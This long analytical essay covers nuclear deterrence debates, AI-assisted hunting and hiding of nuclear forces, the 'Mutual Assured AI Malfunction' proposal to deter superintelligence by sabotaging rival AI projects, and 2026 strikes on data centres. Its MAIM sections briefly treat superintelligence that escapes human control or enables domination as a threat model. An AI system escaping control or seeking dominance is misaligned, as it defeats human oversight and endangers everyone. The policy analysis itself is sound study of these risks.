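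Suppose that winning the crisis is worth 10 to each side, conceding is worth 0, and a nuclear war is worth −100 to the stronger side and −200 to the weaker. A side that gains *v* by winning and loses *c* in a war should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below *v*/(*v* + *c*). This limit is 9 per cent for the stronger side and 5 per cent for the weaker, so if the danger rises gradually, the weaker side concedes first. But if winning is worth 40 to the weaker side, its limit rises to 17 per cent and the stronger side concedes first.

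Kroenig and Jervis could both accept this model, but they disagree about which numbers belong in it. Jervis expected differences in stakes to outweigh differences in damage, especially when both sides would lose most of their cities. Charles Glaser, another scholar of nuclear strategy, raised a similar objection when he opened H-Diplo/ISSF's discussion of Kroenig's 2018 book. Kroenig had measured damage by counting warheads, ruined cities and deaths, and Glaser thought this failed to answer the long-standing analysis of what superiority is worth under MAD.

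The case for superiority is strongest when it comes to protecting allies, which Cold War advocates of damage limitation also had in mind. Few people doubt that a country would retaliate for its own destruction, but Europeans had reason to ask whether an American president would risk losing Boston to defend Berlin. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, accept that credibility is a far more serious problem here. They limit their argument to deterring nuclear attacks on a country's own territory and forces. For that, they think it is enough to have a force that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable retaliation. In their view, additional weapons look like preparations for a first strike and prompt rivals to build more too.

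Governments have usually behaved as though Kroenig were right. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, used American and Soviet archives and interviews to examine whether the superpowers accepted that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Both had the technical basis for a very durable balance by the early-to-mid 1960s, but neither reached a lasting consensus that mutual vulnerability would persist, and each kept trying to escape it with new weapons or strategies. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress, with Kroenig among its twelve members, concluded that the United States needed a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both, to deal with Russia and China together.

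A government's weapons purchases are only indirect evidence of the risks it would take. Preble and Ruiz point out that John F. Kennedy and Ronald Reagan both ran for president amid fears of American inferiority, but once in office both settled nuclear crises with Moscow by compromise.

### Kroenig's nuclear crises

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which he judged that states on both sides had nuclear weapons. They included the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. He identified 26 opposing pairs of states and entered each pair twice, once from each side, making 52 observations. Allowing for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes, he found that states with more warheads than their opponents were more likely to win.

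Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran the analysis. The 52 observations contain less information than 52 independent ones would, because if the United States defeats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union's failure is not a separate fact. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but an error in his data grouped the 26 pairs into 17 clusters. His original *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if superiority made no difference, was 0.003. Fixing the error raised it to 0.039, and a better correction for small samples raised it to 0.072, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

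A *p*-value of 0.072 doesn't show that superiority is useless. The more serious problem is that, even with the more lenient correction, the result loses significance if the analyst drops a single crisis, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 or the scare over a suspected delivery of Soviet MiG fighters to Nicaragua. Several cases are also doubtful. Kroenig counted France as a nuclear participant in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had no usable weapons. He also counted Israel as one in the war of June 1967, although the head of the CIA had told the National Security Council two weeks earlier that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. Estimates of India's arsenal in the years around 2000 ranged from almost none to 90 weapons, and of Pakistan's from 24 to 90, so nobody can be sure which of them was superior.

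Higgins and colleagues found that an assured second-strike capability was more consistently associated with winning than a larger arsenal was. This finding would favour Jervis over Kroenig, but it comes from the same 26 pairs, and Higgins and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin used crises up to 2010 to study how large a nuclear advantage has to be before it matters. Sukin describes the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). Having even one more weapon than the opponent was associated with winning, but this association disappeared when they looked only at crises in which one side had at least twice as many. When one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred it 82 per cent of the time, and states with at least 50 times as many always failed. Their explanation is that a much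 weaker state has to be very determined to enter such a crisis, while the stronger state often has less at stake.

This is a problem for Kroenig's argument, because a 50 to 1 advantage should help more than a 1.1 to 1 advantage. But it doesn't show that building more weapons causes defeat. Each increase in the required ratio leaves fewer crises to study, and the few states with enormous leads, above all the United States, have unusual interests.

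### Sechser and Fuhrmann's coercive threats

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of force. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger used force. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book, Perkovich (2017) reports that threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and threats by other states 32 per cent. Nuclear states did no better against opponents without nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 per cent of the time. In a second set of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions 35 per cent of the time and other states 36 per cent.

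The 20 per cent figure rests on ten successes in 50 threats. Three of those successes were a single event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy artillery from around Sarajevo, which Sechser and Fuhrmann counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. Another was the American demand for elections in the Dominican Republic in 1961, in which nuclear weapons presumably played no part. Even if all 50 threats were independent, ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 33 per cent, a range that includes the rate for states without nuclear weapons. The data can rule out a large nuclear advantage in such threats, but not a small one.

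Success rates can also hide bargaining power. The political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and targets accept half of the demands from each group. Both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states gain three times as much. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on the book pointed out that ambitious states, and states in dangerous regions, are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, so their record may reflect the disputes they face more than the weapons they own.

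Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that most of the cases in both data sets involved no nuclear threat. They looked for demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon and found only ten since 1945, two of which barely qualify. Three of the ten plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the American threat over Cuba in 1962, where the Soviet Union also got some of what it wanted.

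Downes and Glaser also explain why arsenals might predict crisis outcomes so poorly even if leaders think about them constantly. A state that knows it is outmatched can avoid a crisis or back out early. The states that remain when one makes a nuclear threat therefore tend to be evenly matched in combined capability and commitment, so the outcome depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. The nuclear balance should matter more when the threat is a surprise, as it was for Japan, because the target has had no chance to take the balance into account.

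In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald think the search for one general answer is part of the problem. Nuclear crises work in different ways, so results naturally depend on which ones a researcher includes and how the researcher codes them. A Stimson Center commentary on Kroenig's book argues that conclusions about the nuclear balance depend on a few key cases, which do not include Congo and Angola.

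None of these studies tests Wohlstetter's claim directly. They measure who wins disputes between states, while he asked whether a government would attack another's nuclear weapons if it thought it could destroy nearly all of them. No nuclear state has ever tried this against another, so there is no success rate to calculate.

### China's small arsenal

China provides the longest test of whether a few exposed weapons are enough to deter an attack. It exploded its first bomb in 1964 and then expanded its arsenal slowly. In the 1980s and 1990s it had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States. The missiles stood at fixed sites, crews had to fuel them before launch, and China kept the warheads in storage. By Wohlstetter's standards this force was more vulnerable than SAC was in 1956, and the United States had thousands of warheads available to attack it. Neither the United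 States nor the Soviet Union ever attacked China's nuclear force.

Waltz's supporters can fairly claim this as a success, though a qualified one. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over islands in the Ussuri River, Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and China agreed to talks on the border. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this Soviet victory "feeble". Still, China's small arsenal did not prevent a nuclear threat, although it may have helped keep Moscow from carrying it out. In the following decades the United States wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union and had little reason to attack it. Because the forty peaceful years all come from one relationship, they should count as closer to one observation than to forty.

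Chinese leaders no longer seem content with a small force. Nongovernmental estimates cited by the Carnegie Endowment suggest that China added 60 weapons during 2022, a 17 per cent increase, which implies growth from about 350 to about 410. China was also building hundreds of new silos. Milne calculated that the United States could not have escaped Chinese retaliation even if it had attacked the older, smaller force, but that it might have reduced the damage under some conditions. The American and Chinese experts Milne interviewed mostly accepted that both countries were vulnerable, but were unsure that this would last.

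If comparing forces is irrelevant, China's expansion is hard to explain as a means of deterrence. It makes more sense if Chinese planners came to fear that fewer of their weapons would survive than they had assumed.

### Lieber and Press on American accuracy

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case for that fear. In 2006 they published a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. Those forces had shrunk since the Soviet collapse. Russia's missile submarines seldom left port, its mobile missiles seldom left their garrisons, and its early-warning system had large gaps. Lieber and Press assigned the most accurate American warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones to the forces that could react most quickly, then used standard formulas to calculate the probability of destroying the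 targets.

They found that the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and land-based missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than they assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. They concluded that the age of MAD was ending and that the United States was close to nuclear "primacy", the ability to disarm its rivals with a first strike.

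The model's most important assumption was that Russia would be at its peacetime level of alert and would not launch on warning. In a crisis, when an American president might conceivably consider such an attack, Russian submarines and mobile missiles would probably have dispersed. The model is therefore better evidence that Russia's routines were careless in 2006 than that the United States could have disarmed it in a confrontation. As Preble and Ruiz note, Lieber and Press presented primacy as an observation, not a goal, and acknowledged that an adversary afraid of a first strike might do something rash. By 2020, Lieber and Press were arguing that competing for nuclear advantage is rational and that keeping it serves American interests.

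In later work they treat the problem as a general trend. A retaliatory force can survive by being hardened, hidden or numerous, and they argue that technology is weakening the first two protections while arms cuts have weakened the third. The evidence is strong for hardened silos. In a 2017 article they estimated that a typical American land-based warhead had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance by 2017. For submarine-launched warheads, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent over the same period. Submarines had therefore lost one of the features that once made them stabilising, which was that their warheads posed little threat to silos.

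### Finding mobile missiles

Many nuclear states now rely on mobile missiles and submarines, which an attacker has to find before accurate weapons are any use. Lieber and Press concluded that American and allied radar satellites and drones could watch most of North Korea's road network. Radar works through cloud and darkness, which traditionally helped hide launchers. But an attacker would still have to identify which trucks on those roads carry missiles.

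A launcher can also move after a satellite spots it. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives half an hour after the sighting, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead would destroy a truck within five kilometres, the attacker would need at least 16 to cover that area. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would reduce the number to four. Roads and terrain restrict where a real launcher can go, but the example shows why the attacker needs nearly continuous tracking.

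The one large wartime test of hunting mobile missiles came in 1991, when American and allied aircraft spent weeks looking for Iraq's Scud launchers over open desert, with control of the air. An official survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Iraq had used decoys and hidden its launchers under bridges and in culverts. Sensors have improved enormously since then, so the episode is weak evidence of what is possible now, but it is a reason to be wary of confident estimates made before an attack.

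Decoys and short delays matter so much because a disarming attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose, generously, that the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 95 per cent and that the results are independent:

| Mobile launchers | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Success rate per launcher needed for a 90 per cent chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
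| 20 | 1 | 36 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 300 | 15 | Less than 0.0001 per cent | 99.96 per cent |

If Bundy was right that one bomb on one city is a catastrophe, only the third and fourth columns matter, and a force of 100 launchers is still very safe at a 95 per cent loss rate. If Kroenig is right that leaders weigh expected damage, the second column matters too, and going from 100 missiles to five is an enormous loss. The attacker's missile defences would reduce the expected damage further. Two analysts who agree on every technical fact can therefore disagree about whether the same improvement in tracking is trivial or alarming.

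Here too, shared errors can help either side. One successful deception might save many launchers, but an unnoticed flaw, such as a radio signal that every launcher gives off, could expose all of them.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines have historically been easier to track than people often suppose. During much of the Cold War, the United States followed Soviet missile submarines with microphones on the sea floor and with its own submarines. Austin Long, the former Pentagon official who criticised New START's limits, and Brendan Green have argued from this history that retaliatory forces were more vulnerable than the theory of MAD assumed. The Soviet Union later learned how noisy its submarines were, partly from a ring of Americans spying for it. It then built quieter ones and kept its missile submarines in defended waters close to home.

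That history supports both sides. A superpower's submarines were trackable for years, perhaps without its knowledge, but it was able to take countermeasures once it found out.

Some writers expect AI to shift this contest towards the hunters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a sufficiently advanced system might combine data from many sensors to recognise the faint wake and temperature changes that a submarine leaves in the water. These traces are too weak and too mixed with natural noise for people to pick out. The same system could search satellite images continuously for mobile launchers and predict where they would go next. The essay also reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines as they pass through narrow straits.

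Almost all of this is projection. The essay states the strongest claims conditionally and ties them to superintelligence, which some people expect to overturn nuclear deterrence altogether. One of its examples, neutrinos from missile exhausts, is doubtful because chemical rockets don't produce them. AI can sort images and sonar recordings faster than human analysts, but it's less clear that it can track all of an enemy's submarines at once throughout a crisis. The ocean limits what any sensor can pick up, and better software can't recover a signal that never reached the sensor. Still, outsiders can't rule out a secret breakthrough, because a navy that made one would have strong reasons to hide it.

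The clearest recent success against a nuclear force used much simpler means. In June 2025 Ukraine hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases and launched them remotely. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) reports that they destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. It argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation is losing its power and that denial may become more valuable. The bombers were parked in the open, much as SAC's had been in the 1950s. The attack shows that a country without nuclear weapons can destroy exposed nuclear forces, and that Russia's arsenal did not deter a state already fighting for its survival. It did not touch Russia's submarines and mobile missiles, which provide most of the country's ability to retaliate.

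### AI as a means of hiding

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that forecasts like these overlook how AI can also help the side that is hiding. Any system that identifies targets from data can go wrong if an opponent feeds it misleading data, and AI can help design the deception. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that would fill an enemy's sensors with false but believable signals.

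The Modern War Institute essay takes up this argument with examples. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, so a hunter would have to follow dozens of contacts instead of a handful. Forged images could enter a satellite's data. Physical decoys are the example closest to demonstrated practice. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed large numbers of decoys that resemble real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and both have wasted ammunition on them. Those decoys protected ordinary military equipment, often only briefly, so they don't prove that a navy could conceal a submarine for months. But the hider has the easier task, because an attacker has to identify nearly every real weapon correctly, while the defender only has to keep the attacker unsure about a few.

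Geist expects leads in this contest to be short and hard to measure. A government might then struggle to know whether its own weapons were safe, as the Soviet Union did with its submarines. Some governments would respond by building more weapons and searching more aggressively for their rival's. But the uncertainty would also discourage a first strike, because the attacker could not be sure it had found every weapon. Geist considers the consequences "far from obvious."

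The effect of deception depends largely on its target. A drone that sounds like a submarine makes a first strike harder without threatening anyone. But false data in an early-warning system could show officers a screen full of missiles, as happened at NORAD in November 1979, and they might have no uncorrupted sensor to check it against.

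## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes worries that AI, beyond helping navies find submarines, might destroy a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or run an impenetrable missile defence. The first state to build such a system might then disarm a rival whose forces had seemed secure for decades. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But no government can test that in advance, so each has to decide what to do about a rival that seems close to building one.

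In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected governments to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

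### The argument

The case for MAIM has five steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival controls it, the rival can dominate everyone else. If not, the AI could destroy everyone, including the people who built it.
2. The projects that might build one are exposed to sabotage, because they need huge data centres and scarce chips.
3. States will therefore disable any project that seems likely to succeed.
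4. Because states expect this, they will not bid for dominance.
5. States should keep AI projects exposed, and agree on rules, so that the balance lasts.

The first four steps describe the world or predict what governments will do, and only the last is a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default relationship between AI powers, one that exists without any treaty. They say they are describing attacks on AI projects, not advocating them.

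The first step combines two fears, of domination by a rival and of losing control of AI, that lead to different conclusions. Fear of domination depends on the gap between the two countries' AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted in April 2025 that the gap would become large, because China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Fear of losing control applies whatever the size of the gap, and equally to a state's own project, so a government moved only by this fear should stop its own work as well as its rival's.

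The third step requires a nuclear power to attack another's AI industry. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over what looks like harmless research, especially if officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

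Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimated the probability of the prediction, treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

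But in that sequence, the attacks happen before the United States gives way, so by nuclear standards deterrence has already failed. Delaney notes that the United States might hold back from the start if it foresaw this, but his three numbers don't include the chance of that.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in a ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, which could include targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a ladder gives the racing state several chances to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether milder measures work before trying harsher ones.

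Abecassis also notes that the threat shifts near the top of the escalation ladder from sabotaging the project (deterrence by denial) to attacking other targets (deterrence by punishment), which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

A variant of Ellsberg's calculation shows why a government might use the lower levels long before it would consider the higher ones. Suppose that a rival's success would cost a state 100, that the state puts the chance of this at *q*, and that sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. If sabotage carries an expected cost of *C*, including the risk of retaliation, it is worthwhile when

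*q* > *C* / (100*s*)

Covert sabotage might cost 1 and work 20 per cent of the time, so it would be worthwhile if *q* was above 5 per cent. A physical attack might cost 40 and work 80 per cent of the time, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. With these invented numbers, a government that put the danger at 10 per cent would sabotage the project covertly but would not attack it physically. Covert sabotage could therefore be common even if the threat of physical attack was never credible.

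### Keeping AI projects exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make MAIM more stable. States should make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also accept inspections and other transparency measures that help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

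Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could threaten sabotage to demand this transparency. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to know that its rival has crossed a line before it can credibly threaten sabotage, but it may need inspections to find that out. He thinks the only way around this may be to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which amounts to blackmail that states have good reason to resist.

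Under the proposal, states would also avoid hardening their AI projects against each other. This is nearly the opposite of Wohlstetter's advice about bombers, and of what Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which is to make AI infrastructure resilient. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that a project would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. They also ask whether repeated sabotage would keep working, since each attack would show the victim a weakness to fix.

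MAIM's proposal to leave AI projects exposed is modelled on the ABM Treaty, which kept cities undefended but let each side protect a field of missile silos. The analogy works if a data centre is like a city, something its owner would hate to lose. If it is more like a bomber base, which is part of a retaliatory force, MAIM leaves exposed the kind of target that the treaty allowed states to protect.

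### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an addition to MAD, not a replacement for it. The two work quite differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each side leaves exposed | Cities and industry | AI projects |
| What has to survive an attack | Weapons for retaliation | The means of sabotage |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to bring dominance |
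| What the response would be | Destroying the attacker's society | Stopping the project |
| What the response would achieve | Very little, because the attack has already happened | Removing the danger, at least for a while |

The last difference makes MAIM's threat more believable in one respect, because a government that disables a dangerous AI project gets what it wanted. A president whose country had just suffered a nuclear attack, by contrast, would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities, and strategists have long worried that an attacker might count on the president not to retaliate.

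But the same government might also benefit from disabling a project that was not dangerous. In a close race, setting the rival back a year is useful whatever the rival intended. Nuclear retaliation is different, because a government gains nothing by retaliating when it has not been attacked. The ability to sabotage is therefore closer to a first-strike capability against the rival's AI than to a retaliatory one, and each side is restrained by fear of how the other would respond.

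### What would correspond to a second-strike force

What the victim can do next depends on what survives. Most simply, it could sabotage the attacker's project in return, because its spies, hackers and missiles would not normally be inside the data centres that the attacker had disabled. If so, neither side can escape sabotage by striking first, and the situation is much safer than Wohlstetter's gun duel. Access is the weak point, because a secret way into a rival's systems may disappear as soon as the rival finds it, whereas a submarine can stay useful for decades.

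The victim might also rely on its nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If China believed this, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A secure nuclear force could therefore protect an exposed data centre and undermine MAIM.

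This is a problem for the argument's first step. If nuclear forces would survive even a superintelligent opponent, a state that lost the AI race could still deter an attack and would have less reason to risk war over a data centre. If they would not survive, the state has much more reason to stop its rival, but it must act while its own deterrent still works. The Joint Chiefs felt similar pressure in 1954, when they wanted to consider war while the American lead lasted.

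The balance changes again if AI systems become the means of retaliation. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to develop fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations. If a country depended on such agents and ran them in the same data centres where it develops new models, disabling those data centres would stop its AI project and destroy much of its ability to strike back. The retaliatory force itself would be exposed, as it was at SAC's bases in the 1950s. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that train and serve military AI to the airfields and silos on Cold War target lists.

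Ellsberg's critical risk is the chance of an enemy attack above which a government does better by striking first. It can depend heavily on whether the rival's means of sabotage would survive that strike. Suppose that an undisturbed race is worth 0 to a government and losing its own project to a first strike is worth −100. If the rival's means of sabotage would survive, striking first might be worth −80, because the rival would soon disable the attacker's project too. The critical risk is then 80 per cent. If the agents that would carry out the sabotage run in the data centres under attack, striking first might be worth −10, and the critical risk falls to 10 per cent.

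A country could avoid this by keeping copies of its agents on dispersed, protected computers. That would make retaliation more secure, but it would also harden part of the country's AI infrastructure, and a rival might have trouble telling whether the protected computers were running weapons or developing a superintelligence.

### The seven conditions

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that they think make MAD work, and compared MAIM with each:

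1. *A clear red line.* A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. A state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack.
2. *Visible attacks.* A country can see missiles coming. It might miss a concealed AI project, or misjudge what a visible one could do.
3. *Clear attribution.* The victim of a nuclear attack knows who launched it. An AI could make a cyberattack look like another country's work.
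4. *Retaliatory forces that survive.* Nobody knows whether a state could still strike back after an attack by advanced AI.
5. *Retaliation that succeeds.* Sabotage might fail, and the victim might rebuild or move its work elsewhere.
6. *Weapons that stay under control.* Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, but advanced AI might escape human control.
7. *Mutual understanding.* Nuclear powers understand MAD, while governments do not yet operate by the rules of MAIM.

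They judged that MAIM lacks clear red lines, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and were unsure about the other three conditions.

Some of these comparisons don't fit the proposal. One commenter on the article objected that MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI systems, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be easy to trace. MAD also met the conditions less fully than the list implies. Officers received false warnings of attack in 1979 and 1983, and for years the Soviet Union did not know how easily the United States could follow its submarines.

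The problems of visibility, red lines and the lack of mutual understanding are harder to dismiss. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is more difficult than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, because a government that has never heard of the threat, or thinks it absurd, will not change its plans in response.

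Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should try to make China more concerned about superintelligence. That would make Chinese threats more credible, but in the calculation above it would also raise *q* and therefore the chance that China would attack. Conversely, Rendall and colleagues argue that complacency about superintelligence may reduce the risk of preventive war.

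### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in September 2025. They argued that MAIM should not be judged by tests designed for MAD, because MAD depends on retaliation and MAIM depends on preemption. A state would disable a rival's project when it saw the project as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked, so it would not need a force that could survive a first strike. They also argued that the saboteur could stay anonymous, because the risk of losing a project to sabotage can discourage investment in it even if no one knows who is responsible.

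This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM lacks a retaliatory force like MAD's, although the original paper used the phrase "retaliatory response". It doesn't answer Wildeford and Delaney's other point about retaliation, that the racing state might retaliate against the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

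Their argument about attribution also fits poorly with the escalation ladder. They want states to use early, limited sabotage to communicate growing alarm and a willingness to go further. But if the victim can't tell who caused a failure, or whether it was an accident, it can't know whose demands to meet. Anonymous sabotage can therefore slow a project, but it doesn't work as a warning.

The sabotage they call "preemption" is also closer to prevention, because an AI project is not an imminent attack and its owner might never use the result to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that rivals could not trust promises to use it peacefully. These arguments may justify sabotage, but they are the traditional case for preventive war, and the original paper called the sabotage "preventive". Unlike an imminent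 attack, a future threat also leaves time for other remedies.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede a good deal in their reply. They say that MAIM and MAD differ significantly in structure, and if so, the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would work. They also hope only to delay superintelligence for "some years", until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can verify. And they argue that MAIM could be useful even if a determined state kept racing, because the threat would make that state spend money on protection and might steer it away from intelligence recursion.

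These aims are more modest than preventing any bid for dominance, and easier to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja also insist that the alternative to MAIM is a race in which frightened governments might attack without agreed rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation. But the threat of sabotage could lead a state to harden its project, as Hendrycks and Khoja allow, and MAIM is supposed to prevent such hardening. They think rivals could then take the hardening as confirmation of hostile intent and consider "sober next steps", but a government that only feared sabotage would have the same reason to harden its project.

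## How exposed AI infrastructure is to attack

MAIM assumes that rivals can disable any serious AI project. Some of what such a project needs is easy to destroy, but the effect of sabotage also depends on how quickly the owner can replace what it loses and whether copies exist elsewhere. Both differ greatly between a building, a chip factory and a computer file.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

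Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain by landing close to it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks that had begun the day before and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A doctoral student at Georgia Tech described the strikes as the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime.

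AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones", which are physically separate and have their own power, cooling and networks. A customer who uses two zones can lose one and stay online. But the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and cut the power to one in Bahrain. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, the strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists computing, storage and databases among them and reports that the failures spread to three large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem.

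Availability zones protect well against fires and power cuts, which rarely happen in two places at once. If each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of being out of action on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. That figure does not apply in a war, which threatens all three zones at once, just as a shared fault could have invalidated Wohlstetter's calculation about the ten bombers.

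Recovery was slow, and at the end of April AWS expected it to take several more months. On July 21 Iran attacked the Bahrain site again, with missiles, and claimed to have destroyed it. On September 15 AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. According to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*, the company was still trying to recover resources in the other two Emirati zones and was replacing damaged equipment, which it expected to take more months. Because of the July attack, it is hard to say how much of the loss in Bahrain dates from March. The Emirati sites are the clearer case, and they were still not fully working more than six months after the drones hit them.

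AWS's customers recovered much faster than its damaged data centers. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS has not disclosed how many customers lost data permanently.

### What Iran said

Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the attack on Bahrain was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike. After the July attack, they again cited Amazon's work for the American military.

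Nobody has shown that the damaged sites were doing such work. The United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the country or on its own bases unless it gives special permission. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these data centres. It suggests Iran also wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest. That would make the strikes punishment of America's allies, whereas MAIM's main threat is to stop a particular project.

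### Strikes inside Iran

Missiles also hit buildings in Iran that contained computing facilities, although it is less clear that the attackers chose them for that reason. On March 11 a missile struck a Bank Sepah building on Haghani Street in Tehran. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reports that the strike destroyed the bank's "digital security center". But according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), Iran's military called the building a bank branch and said the attack gave the Revolutionary Guards a "free hand" to strike economic targets.

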